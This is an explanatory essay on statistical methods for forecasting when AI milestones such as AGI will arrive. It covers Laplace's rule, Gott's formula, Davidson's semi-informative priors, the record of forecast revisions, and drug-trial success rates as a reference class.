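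The chance that the next attempt succeeds can also fall after each failure, instead of rising, if the searcher forgets where she has looked. Falk and colleagues consider a professor who forgets which drawers she has opened and may open the same one again. After seven failures, the chance that the letter is in her desk is still 61%, but the chance that her next attempt finds it has dropped from 10% to 7.6%. AI researchers who kept retrying failed ideas would be in the same position.

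Years without the milestone help much more in ruling out high annual probabilities than in telling low ones apart. In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon compared the arrival of AI to a yearly toss of a coin with unknown bias. By then, 56 years had passed since the Dartmouth conference, where the field began. A coin with a 10% chance of landing on "AI" would fail 56 times in a row only 0.3% of the time. A 1% coin would do so 57% of the time and a one-in-a-million coin almost always, so the 56 failures hardly help distinguish an expected wait of a century from one of a million years. That distinction has to come from the prior probabilities assigned to the coin's possible biases, which Laplace's rule and its successors are ways of choosing.

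Another year of data can also widen the forecast. In the two-rate example, the 80% interval runs from 1 to 80 years at the start and from 3 to 107 years after ten years without the milestone. When a reader asked whether a year of new data should reduce its uncertainty, AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that the forecast may spread over more years if the milestone comes to look further off.

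### Forecasts with a deadline

Many forecasting questions ask whether something will happen by a fixed date D. If the milestone has not arrived by time t, the chance that it misses the deadline is

P(T > D | T > t) = S(D)/S(t)

S(D) is fixed, and S(t) can only fall as t moves forward. So with no other news, the chance of missing the deadline can only rise, until it reaches 100% on that date. This is true of every distribution, including those with a rising hazard. A forecaster can draw the whole path in advance as a conditional prediction curve, which gives the forecast for each later date assuming the only news is that the event hasn't happened.

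If the hazard is constant, a 40% forecast that a milestone will arrive within ten years should fall to 23% after five years without the milestone and 5% after nine, with the original deadline unchanged. If the hazard rises over time, the forecast still falls, but more of the fall comes later. Under a Weibull distribution with k = 2, for example, it should be 32% after five years and 9% after nine.

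A forecaster who expects to believe something tomorrow should usually believe it today, so the average of the possible future forecasts should equal the current one. That average must include the cases the curve leaves out, in which the milestone arrives and the probability jumps to 100%. In the constant-hazard example, there is a 22.5% chance that the milestone arrives in the first five years and a 77.5% chance that it doesn't, in which case the forecast falls to 22.5%. The average is 22.5% + 77.5% × 22.5%, or 40%, which is the original forecast.

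Someone who keeps the same probability for a fixed deadline as years pass without the milestone is therefore implying that other news has made it more likely. Suppose a forecaster said in January 2020 that there was a 30% chance of a milestone by January 2030, and in January 2026 still says 30%. Under a constant hazard, six years without the milestone should have cut the figure to 13%. To stay at 30%, the forecaster must believe that the hazard is about two and a half times what it seemed in 2020. That could well be right for AI, given how much has happened since. But if the forecaster hasn't reconsidered the question since 2020, the 30% is out of date.

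A forecaster who repeats "a 50% chance within 20 years" every January moves the date back by a year each time. If the forecaster has learned nothing else, this is correct only if the hazard (the chance of arrival each year, given that the milestone hasn't yet arrived) is constant and the forecaster was certain of its value all along.

### "Always 20 years away"

Sceptics often say that human-level AI has always been 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, checked this against 95 dated predictions going back to the 1950s. Of these, 21 of 62 predictions by "experts" and 13 of 33 by "non-experts" put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. One suggested motive for choosing such a date is to make the forecaster's work seem relevant with little risk of being proved wrong before they retire.

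Part of that analysis rested on a misread spreadsheet column. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Armstrong and Sotala thought the column recorded whether people were experts, when it recorded how they had reached their predictions. Both agreed with the correction. After Armstrong re-sorted the predictions, 54% of those by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers and 47% of those by futurists. The predictions still cluster in that range, though less so among other AI researchers. But they come mostly from different people writing in different decades, so they cannot show whether any one person kept postponing the date.

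When a year passes without the milestone, a forecast's median date has to move later, and forecasts differ only in how far. If S(t) is the probability the original forecast gave to the milestone not arriving within t years, then after t years without it the new median is the time at which S falls to half of S(t). This is later than the old median, where S is one half, because S(t) is below 1.

| Belief at the start | Median wait at first | Median wait after ten empty years | Median date moves later by |
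|---|---|---|---|
| Rising hazard (Weibull, k = 2, b = 10 years) | 8 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| Constant hazard of 0.1 | 7 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| Worked example with a 10% never-share | 14 years | 20 years | 16 years |
| Hazard of 0.2 or 0.02, equally likely | 9 years | 27 years | 28 years |

When a forecaster's median moves later after a year without the milestone, the update is correct if the earlier distribution already implied the move, or if bad news explains whatever part of the move it didn't imply. Readers can check the first condition against a full published distribution but not against a single predicted year, which is another reason to publish the distribution instead.

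Pushing the forecast date back shows error when the earlier forecasts gave very little probability to what then happened. If each forecast assumes that the milestone has not yet arrived, the probabilities of missing successive windows multiply. Someone who said "50% within 20 years" at the start of three successive 20-year periods, and saw nothing happen, gave that outcome a one-in-eight chance, which is mild evidence against the forecaster. Someone who said "90% within five years" at the start of three successive five-year periods gave the same outcome a one-in-a-thousand chance, and a fourth forecast from them should not be taken seriously without a good explanation of the misses. Elon Musk said nearly every year from 2015 to 2025 that Tesla's cars would be fully self-driving within about a year. Even if each statement had meant only 50%, ten misses in a row would have a probability of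 about one in a thousand.

There is also a selection effect, since forecast dates move later only for milestones that haven't arrived. Once a milestone arrives, people stop counting it among those that are always some way off.

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts are a good test because AI Futures Project has published their history. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about four and a half years away in December 2022 and about five years away in January 2026. These two medians alone don't count against the forecaster, though a critic could call them "always five years away". If the hazard had been constant, a median wait of four and a half years would have implied a better than 60% chance that three years would pass without AGI, and the forecaster should have given the same wait again after those three years.

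The path between them is harder to explain by the passage of time. Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 until January 2025, then slipped by about three and a half years within a year. Under a constant or rising hazard, a year without the milestone can move the median by at most one year, so most of the change must have come from something else. Kokotajlo mentioned a new argument about how much work would remain once AI had mastered the existing benchmarks, and a slowdown in the gains from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Eli Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2035 between April and November 2025, and Lifland gave the correction of an error in the group's own model as one reason.

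Other forecasters also revised their timelines in 2025. According to Wiblin (2026), timelines shortened early in the year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, then lengthened in the second half and ended up longer than they had been at the start. A few months without AGI cannot explain a swing that large. It may reflect real news in both directions, but it looks at least partly like overreaction.

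AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI earlier by about a year and a half, mainly because the length of the coding tasks AI could complete was growing faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo's estimate of its doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4. If the two had simply been postponing a failed prediction, one would expect their dates to keep moving later.

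AI Futures Project can also learn from a year without the milestone by comparing events with the dated steps in its *AI 2027* scenario and estimating how fast they are progressing relative to it. In summer 2026 the group put the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo noted that a pace of 60% would mean early 2028. This method works only while events roughly follow the scenario, and some have not. For example, the scenario predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen.

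## What can be inferred from how long people have already tried?

If each year of AI research is like a toss of a coin with an unknown bias, a forecaster has to decide how likely each bias was before the first toss. The simplest choice is to treat every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely, as Pierre-Simon Laplace did when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. With the same assumption, a forecaster can estimate the chance of success next year from the number of years without success.

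Let p be the unknown chance of success in each trial. For a known p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of p, it is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

The chance that the next m trials also fail, given n failures so far, is the chance of n + m failures divided by the chance of n:

P(m more failures) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

With m = 1, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession for a record without successes. It gives the same answer as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and taking the share of successes.

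Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Counting from the Dartmouth conference of 1956, he had 64 failed years by 2020. The rule then gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance in the next year. For the 16 years to the end of 2036, it gives

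1 − 65/81 = 20%

Davidson thought 20% was too high because of what the rule would have implied in 1956. It would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year, 91% within ten years and 94% within 16. The 16-year estimate falls to 20% only because of the record of failure since then. But people already had good reason in 1956 to expect a long project, since ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year.

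### A rule without a unit of time

Laplace's rule also gives different answers for different trial lengths. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 83% if each trial lasts two years and 99% if each lasts a month.

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the problem with two imaginary seismologists who have watched a region for a decade without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single failed trial and gives a two-thirds chance of another quiet decade. The other treats it as ten failed trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because, before seeing any data, both assumed a 50% chance of an earthquake per trial, which implied a 50% chance of a quiet decade for the first seismologist but only 1 in 11 for the second.

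The answers converge as the trials get shorter. If a past wait of length T is cut into N trials, a further wait of length t contains N × t/T of them. Putting these numbers into Laplace's formula and letting N grow without limit gives

S(t) = 1/(1 + t/T)

This is Epoch AI's time-invariant rule for an event that has not happened yet. It gives the forecast of someone who believes the hazard is constant but has no idea how large it is. For AGI in 2020, T is 64 years and t is 16, so S is 0.8 and the chance of arrival is again 20%. Yearly trials give 19.8% and monthly trials give 20.0%. After 64 years the length of a trial hardly affects the result, although it made a large difference for the first decade.

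Under this rule, the remaining wait has an even chance of being longer than the wait so far. After 70 years without reaching a milestone, the median remaining wait is another 70 years, and the 80% interval runs from 8 to 630 years. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using the rule when the past wait is much shorter than the forecast period, or when there is good reason to think success takes a long time. AGI meets the second condition, and for such cases they recommend an approach like Davidson's.

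### Gott's formula

Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, reached the same formula from a different starting point. Gott, an astrophysicist, had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the time of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that he had come during the middle half of the wall's life. If he came at the start of that half, three-quarters of the wall's life remained, or 24 years. If he came at the end, a quarter remained, or two years and eight months. He therefore gave a 50% chance that the wall's remaining life would be between those two figures. The wall came down 20 years after his visit.

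Gott's argument gives something of age T a chance of 1/(1 + t/T) of lasting at least another t, as Caves (2000) shows in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. Caves rejects it as a universal rule. For a stranger celebrating her 50th birthday, the formula gives an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. Both chances are too high because the formula doesn't use what we know about how long people live.

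Caves says the mistake is in going from "my visit came at a random time" to a probability for how long the wall will last. That step needs a prior distribution for the total duration. Gott's formula follows from a prior whose density is inversely proportional to the duration, which suits someone who cannot say whether the thing usually lasts for minutes or millennia. Applied to AGI in 1957, the formula would have given an even chance of arrival within a year, the same mistake Davidson found in Laplace's rule.

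### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept the assumption of a constant but unknown chance of success and changed the prior. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and afterwards learned each year only how many people worked on AI, how much computing power they used, and that they had not built AGI. This person would know something about how research usually goes but nothing about how AI works. Davidson therefore called the resulting forecast, which has four inputs, a semi-informative prior.

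The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance that the very first trial succeeds, which Laplace's rule sets at 1/2. The number of virtual successes, v, determines how firmly the forecaster holds to that starting estimate. The regime start-time is the date from which failures count as evidence. The trial definition states what counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

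1/(N + n/v)

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and fifty trials fail. With one virtual success, the chance of success on the next trial drops to 1/150. With a tenth of a virtual success, it drops to 1/600, which Davidson considered an overreaction, since fifty failures are not surprising when each trial had a 1% chance. With ten virtual successes, it drops only to 1/105, which he thought was too small a change. He preferred between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes. As the number of virtual successes grows, the forecaster becomes more certain of the starting estimate, and the chance per trial approaches a constant 1/100.

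With one virtual success, the chance of m more failures after n failures is

(N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + m)

For AGI, Davidson's central first-trial probability was 1/300. The chance of success between 2020 and 2036 is then

1 − (299 + 64)/(299 + 80) = 1 − 363/379 = 4.2%

Laplace's rule is the same formula with N = 2. Davidson's version is also equivalent to the time-invariant rule with 299 imaginary years of failure added to the 64 real ones.

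The 64 years without AGI make little difference to this result. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, they lower a 5.1% chance of AGI over 16 years by less than one percentage point. With 1/1000, they lower the chance from 1.6% to 1.5%. Davidson concluded that the long wait cannot justify a very low probability for the near future. Someone who uses only this kind of evidence and arrives at a figure far below 5% must have thought from the outset that AGI would probably take many centuries.

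For the same reason, the start date most affects the forecasts of people who were optimistic at the beginning. The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036 for three start dates. Around 2000, a billion-dollar project could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's, based on an estimate by Davidson's colleague Joe Carlsmith. Around 1650, philosophers began trying to represent reasoning as a system of symbols.

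| First-trial probability | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

If every year counts equally and the count starts in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, the central estimate falls to 0.2%. But a year in the Bronze Age brought far less technological progress than a year today. When Davidson weighted years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as 139 to 220 modern years, and the estimate was about 3%.

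### What other ambitious projects suggest

The first-trial probability matters more than any other input, and AI's own record says little about it. Davidson took it from four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
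| High-impact technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class, Davidson listed eleven successful research efforts, with a median completion time of 75 years. His cautious estimate of 1/300 gives a 25% chance of success within a century, and his optimistic one gives about 50% within fifty years. A list of successes makes research look quicker than it is because it leaves out efforts that failed or are still under way, which survival analysis calls censored cases. Davidson recognised this bias and tried to correct for it in the cautious estimate, but he had no count of the missing cases.

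The second class is a check against absurd conclusions. Davidson supposed that scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies. If each had a high chance of success per year, several should arrive every decade, but he expected fewer than one every twenty years. The third class uses the rarity of comparable changes to limit the chance of AGI. Davidson assumed that there have been two such changes in history, and that the chance of another in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress. For the fourth class, he used data from AI Impacts, which had found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. He had better data for this class than for the other three, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

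Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. He called all four arguments weak and thought that reasonable people could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. Tripling 1/300 to 1/100 raises the result from 4.2% to 8.9%. The formula's main input also depends on a disputable judgement about which past projects AGI resembles. His reviewers suggested including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which would lower the estimate.

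### Researchers and computing power as trials

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He chose percentage increases because he did not know even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI would need. They also fit a common economic model of research, in which each 1% increase in cumulative effort raises the level of technology by a fixed percentage.

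If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, every year contains the same number of these trials, and faster growth means more of them. As his benchmark for a typical field, Davidson used the 4.3% a year at which American research effort grew between 1930 and 2014. For AI he used about 11%, based on the growth in published papers. Each year of AI research then contains about two and a half times as many trials as a typical year. The 64 years to 2020 count as about 160 typical years and the next 16 as about 40, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is

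40/(299 + 160 + 40) = 8%

The extra trials add to both the past failures and the future chances, but the 299 imaginary failures stay the same, so the result goes up. The faster the steady growth, the closer the result would get to 20%, the answer from the time-invariant rule.

In the third definition, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power, or compute, that anyone has used to develop an AI system. To compare compute with research, Davidson drew on an OpenAI analysis of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given result 44-fold, or about five and a half halvings. He estimated that total research effort had roughly doubled over the same period, so he assumed that one doubling of research is worth about five doublings of compute.

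Davidson expected compute to become 100 times cheaper by 2036 and considered two possible costs for that year's largest training run, $100 million and $100 billion. On these assumptions, the years to 2020 count as roughly 190 years of typical research. The 16 years from 2020 to 2036 count as about 36 years at the lower cost, which gives about a 7% chance of AGI by 2036, and about 69 years at the higher cost, which gives about a 12% chance.

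He also tried anchoring the compute estimate in biology. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does in its first 30 years, which he put at 10²⁴ operations. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 12%, averaged over the two levels of spending. Suppose instead that the 50% point is the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. The chance rises to about 17%, even though this assumption makes AGI look far harder.

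The start date explains this. In the evolutionary version, Davidson began counting failures only at 10²¹ operations, enough to run a brain for two weeks, reasoning that developers would need at least that much to test an AGI. The largest training run of 2020, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, was only about 300 times larger, so there had been few failures to lower the forecaster's probability. A fourth compute model, which spread the probability evenly over each tenfold increase between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ operations, gave 22%. Davidson averaged all four and got 15%. Much of the difference between 4% and 15% comes from the late start date in some of the models, and the rest from the rapid growth in compute.

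### The combined estimate

Davidson then combined the three trial definitions with the possibility that AGI cannot be built. In the central case, he gave each trial definition 30% of the initial weight and impossibility 10%. He then used Bayes' rule to update these weights for the absence of AGI up to 2020, so a model that assigned a high probability to AGI by then lost weight to the others.

| | Low | Central | High |
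|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on impossibility | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The high case also puts 80% of its weight on late start dates. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives more probabilities from the central curve: about 6% before 2030 and 11% before 2050, with a median after 2100.

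The probability that AGI is impossible grows with each year of failure, as the never-share did in the earlier examples. Suppose it starts at 20%, with the rest of the weight on the calendar-year model. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, it reaches 23% by 2020, and including it lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, it reaches 67% and lowers the chance from 18% to 5.9%, slightly below the 6.3% that results from 1/100. A forecaster who expected early success but allowed that the goal might be impossible should by now suspect that it is. Davidson thought a jump from 20% to 67% implausible and took it as a reason to avoid such high first-trial probabilities.

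### Is research a series of independent trials?

Readers of the explainer's copy on LessWrong, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, argued about whether the model made sense at all. One commenter said that there is no clear-cut first trial and that inventions don't have a constant chance of success. The commenter argued that the earliest attempts have practically no chance, and that success becomes nearly inevitable once the prerequisites are in place. For example, thousands of ancient Greek inventors could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light bulb.

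Another commenter replied that Thomas Edison had tested thousands of plant materials for the filament, with no better odds on the last than on the first. The critic answered that Edison's search was only the last part of almost a century of work on electric lighting. The critic seems right, because a constant chance of success fits a short search through many similar candidates much better than it fits seven decades of AI research in which computers, methods and funding all changed.

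Davidson accepted that the assumption is unrealistic but argued that it does little harm. The difficulty about the first trial is easier to answer. In his calculations, he divided time and effort into very small pieces and set the first-trial probability using statements such as "a 25% chance within a century", so nobody has to identify a first attempt.

He suggested two ways to meet the objection that early success was impossible: starting the count later, or using a model in which AGI requires several separate achievements. Suppose AGI has a 25% chance of arriving in the first century of research, however many achievements it requires. The chance by 2036 is then 4.2% with one achievement, 5.4% with two, and 6.9% with a hundred. Requiring more achievements makes success less likely in the early decades, so more of the 25% falls in the later ones. These models assume only that at least one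 achievement is missing, and a forecaster who knew that several were missing would get a different answer. For example, if three independent achievements were each missing after 64 years, and Laplace's rule gave each a 20% chance by 2036, the chance of getting all three by then would be 0.8%.

In Appendix 12, Davidson drops the assumption that research consists of independent trials. His inputs produce a distribution over the total time or effort that AGI will take, which a forecaster can adopt directly. The first-trial probability then sets the curve's initial height, and the number of virtual successes controls how quickly it falls. Davidson argues that any other reasonable curve with the same starting beliefs would change the probability of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two. For example, a known, constant hazard of 1/300 gives 5.2%, compared with his 4.2%.

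His other comparison is less reassuring. He reports 5.3% for a curve that, as seen from 1956, gives every calendar year the same probability. That figure is 16/300, but 64 of the 300 possible years had already passed without AGI by 2020, so it should be 16/236, or 6.8%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the same correction raises his 16% to 16/36, or 44%, which is five times the 8.9% from his own model.

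A forecaster with that last belief would have been certain in 1956 that AGI would arrive by 2056. Davidson says his framework does not suit people who have such an end date, and he recommends other distributions for them. His claim about the factor of two therefore holds near his central estimate, for forecasters with no end date. He also described the argument as inconclusive and listed about a dozen families of curves he had not tested.

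### The evidence that Davidson set aside

The objection that progress is visible differs from the others because Davidson agreed with it. The person in isolation never sees what an AI system can do. By design, the method excludes AI research achievements, estimates of how far researchers have come towards AGI, expert opinion, and arguments from physics or computer science about what is possible. Davidson admitted that the models anchored in biology depart slightly from these restrictions.

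He thought this kind of method was of little use where people can measure their progress towards a goal, or where there would be clear signs long in advance. For example, nobody would forecast a large settlement on Mars by counting the years without one, because the preparations would be obvious.

In 2021, Davidson expected the missing evidence to lower the probability for the next few years, because AI systems were then far from AGI. He therefore suggested assuming that AGI would not arrive by 2025, which reduced the central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Someone who thinks no system had met his definition by the start of 2026 would get 4.6% from the 2021 model at that date.

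Current forecasts put the date far earlier than Davidson's central estimate, which was after 2100. The Metaculus median is 2030, and even Ord's broad distribution has its median in 2038. The three forecasts define the milestone differently, but not by enough to explain the gap.

Most of the gap must come from evidence that the person in isolation would not have, such as the length of the software tasks that AI can complete in METR's tests. According to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), this length was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically, though a single jump early in the year may explain the faster pace.

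A probability of 4.6% corresponds to odds of about 1 to 21. By Bayes' rule, a forecaster who moves from there to an even chance of AGI by 2036 must believe that what AI systems have done is about 21 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it does not. A forecaster who starts from Davidson's high estimate of 18% needs a factor of less than five.

A factor of 21 is demanding but not outlandish. General-purpose systems already do long pieces of skilled work and improve every few months, which would be surprising if AGI were still centuries away. It would be less surprising if AGI were a few decades away, but in that case AGI would still arrive after 2036. The forecaster therefore has to judge whether recent progress points to AGI in ten years rather than thirty, which is much harder than judging whether it points to ten years rather than three hundred.

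## What can drug-development failure rates teach about AI milestones?

Tom Davidson's most informative reference class for AGI was a list of eleven successful research efforts, with no count of the failures. Drug companies have left a much fuller record. *The endless frontier?* (Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues, 2020) draws on 50,150 drug projects, most with dated stages and a known outcome. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, yet regulators approve new drugs every year. Someone can similarly doubt each approach to an AI milestone but expect one of them to work, and the drug record shows what that implies about dates.

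### From the first human trial to approval

*New Drug Development* (Adams and Brantner, 2003) describes how a drug reaches the US market. After laboratory and animal tests, a company gives the drug to between 20 and 80 healthy volunteers to learn how the body handles it and what side effects it has (Phase I). It then looks for early signs of effectiveness in several hundred patients (Phase II) and weighs benefits against risks in up to a few thousand (Phase III). If the results are good, the company applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether it may sell the drug.

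The likelihood of approval is the probability that a drug entering a given phase eventually wins approval. For a drug entering Phase I, it is the product of four pass rates, each measured among drugs that reached that stage:

L = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

The most cited recent figures come from a 2021 report by BIO, the US biotechnology trade association, which covers 2011 to 2020. The report includes 9,704 development programmes at 1,779 companies, according to *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025). *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) upd ​ates the figures to 2014 to 2023, using the same database.

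| Stage | Pass rate, 2011–2020 | Approval chance on entering the stage | Pass rate, 2014–2023 | Approval chance on entering the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52.0% | 7.9% | 47.3% | 6.7% |
| Phase II | 28.9% | 15% | 28.0% | 14% |
| Phase III | 57.8% | 52% | 55.0% | 50% |
| FDA review | 90.6% | 91% | 91.8% | 92% |

Phase II is the hardest stage to pass, and passing it more than triples a drug's chances of approval. According to BIO, approved drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get there from the start of Phase I.

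The 7.9% success rate combines the Phase I record of one generation of drugs with the Phase III record of another, so no actual group of drugs had that rate. The drugs in Phase III in 2012 had entered Phase I years earlier, when pass rates were different. Statisticians calculate life expectancy the same way, from this year's death rates at every age. Such figures are accurate for new entrants only if the rates don't change.

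The result also depends on where counting starts. Adams and Brantner quote an FDA estimate that one drug in 1,000 gets through laboratory and animal testing to a proposed human trial. Counting from the start of laboratory testing, the 7.9% becomes about one in 13,000.

### Why estimates run from 2% to 26%

Researchers disagree widely about the success rate from Phase I, partly because they count different things. If a company tests a drug against three diseases and wins approval for one, researchers who count drugs record one success out of one, while those who count indications (drug-disease pairs) record one out of three. Hay, Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *Clinical development success rates for investigational drugs*, found that counting every indication lowered the success rate in all phases. Their overall rate was 10.4%, against 15.3% when they counted only each drug's lead indication,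 the one furthest along. Kimmitt and Vieira (2020), in *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D*, point out that the lead-indication figure is biased upwards, because another indication takes over as the lead when the first one fails.

Schuhmacher and colleagues counted drugs, whereas BIO and Chancellor count indications. They found that 18 large companies tested 2,092 drugs between 2006 and 2022 and won 274 approvals. Their headline approval rate of 14.3% averages the companies' separate rates, so Eisai's 38 drugs count as much as Pfizer's 234. Pooling all the drugs gives 13.1%.

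Censoring causes more trouble. A drug that entered Phase I in 2021 appears in Schuhmacher and colleagues' total but had almost no chance of approval by 2022, while some approvals early in the period were of drugs that had entered trials before it began. These errors push the rate in opposite directions, and Schuhmacher and colleagues could not correct for either. Kimmitt and Vieira describe a clearer case from 2001. Drugs that entered trials in the 1980s had success rates of 20.5% to 23.2%. The rate seemed to drop to 17.2% for drugs that entered in 1990–1992, mostly because many were still in development.

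Measuring each phase separately, and leaving out drugs still in that phase, avoids part of this problem but introduces another. Suppose 30% of drugs pass a phase, successes take three years, failures take two, and the number of drugs entering grows by 10% a year. This year's failures then come from a larger group of entrants than this year's successes, so the measured pass rate is 28%.

Missing records also affect estimates of success rates. Kimmitt and Vieira review a 2019 study by Wong, Siah and Lo, who found drugs in Phase III with no Phase II trial on record. They counted these drugs as having passed Phase II, since they could hardly have reached Phase III otherwise, and estimated an overall success rate of 13.8%.

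Pammolli and colleagues counted a drug as a success only if it reached the next phase within four years, so slow successes usually counted as failures. For phases that began between 2010 and 2013, Kimmitt and Vieira convert the results into pass rates of 44.5%, 19.6%, 31.2% and 71.3%, which multiply to 1.9%.

The studies also disagree about the trend. Chancellor reports that the likelihood of approval has declined steadily, from 10.4% in the 2014 study to 9.6%, 7.9% and now 6.7%, but Pammolli and colleagues found that failure rates had recently fallen. Both could be right, because Pammolli and colleagues compared phases that began in 2010–2013 with those of the previous decade, while Chancellor's latest figures cover later years. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, put the failure rate in human trials at about 80–91% since the 1960s. Several of them belong to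 groups that oppose animal testing, and they use the figures to argue for replacing it, but their range agrees with most of the other estimates.

Drug success rates can fall for reasons other than companies becoming worse at finding drugs. The Phase I pass rate fell from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40% in 2021–2023, which Chancellor attributes to companies looking for signs of effectiveness earlier and dropping weak drugs sooner. This would be an improvement if later pass rates had risen as a result, but they fell too. Other explanations are the growing share of cancer drugs, which have a 4.7% likelihood of approval, and the possibility that researchers have already found the easiest drugs.

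### Time and failure in one model

The approval rate and the average duration of successes are separate figures, but a drug's time in a phase can also be evidence about whether it will succeed. Duration models, another name for survival models, estimate the two together. Barrenho and Miraldo (2018), in *R&D Success in Pharmaceutical Markets*, recommend a version with competing risks. At any time t, a drug in Phase II has a hazard a(t) of moving on to Phase III and a hazard b(t) of being abandoned. The chance that it ever moves on is

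∫₀^∞ a(t) exp(−∫₀ᵗ [a(u) + b(u)] du) dt

With constant hazards this reduces to a/(a + b), the same formula that gave the chance of a permanent obstacle arriving before an AI milestone. Adams and Brantner found that drugs that passed Phase II took 2.4 years on average. If the hazards are constant, that average and BIO's pass rate of 28.9% imply a hazard of 0.12 a year for passing and 0.30 a year for being abandoned. A drug still in Phase II after four years would then have the same 28.9% chance of passing as on its first day.

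In practice, drugs that take longer seem less likely to succeed, according to a duration model that Abrantes-Metz, Adams and Metz fitted in 2004 to public data on drugs in late-stage development. Drugs from larger firms were more likely to succeed, and did so faster in the later phases. If the hazard of moving on halved after three years in the example above, a drug still waiting at that point would have only a 17% chance of reaching Phase III.

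Such a pattern has at least two possible explanations. A long trial may reveal problems, or the best drugs may pass quickly and leave the weaker ones behind, as happened when Proschan pooled air conditioners with different failure rates. A later paper by the same three economists, *Determinants of Pharmaceutical Review, Success and Duration*, used "mixed" hazard models, which allow for unrecorded differences between drugs. In either case, a forecaster who sees a project run late should lower the probability that it ever succeeds as well as move its expected date.

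Kimmitt and Vieira report that the 2004 study's pass rates multiply to 26.4%, far above most other estimates, and that the study does not explain why so many drugs passed Phase II. Gaps in the data may be part of the reason. Adams and Brantner found that, in the same commercial database and for the same years, almost half of the drugs with a Phase III record had no record of an earlier phase. They warned that drugs in such a sample probably do better than average, and a more sophisticated model cannot recover the unrecorded failures.

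### When will the FDA approve an AI-discovered drug?

Drug-development failure rates apply directly to one AI milestone, the full FDA approval of a drug that AI discovered or designed. As of October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any such drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest candidate is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Nimbus discovered and Takeda now owns. The FDA is due to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

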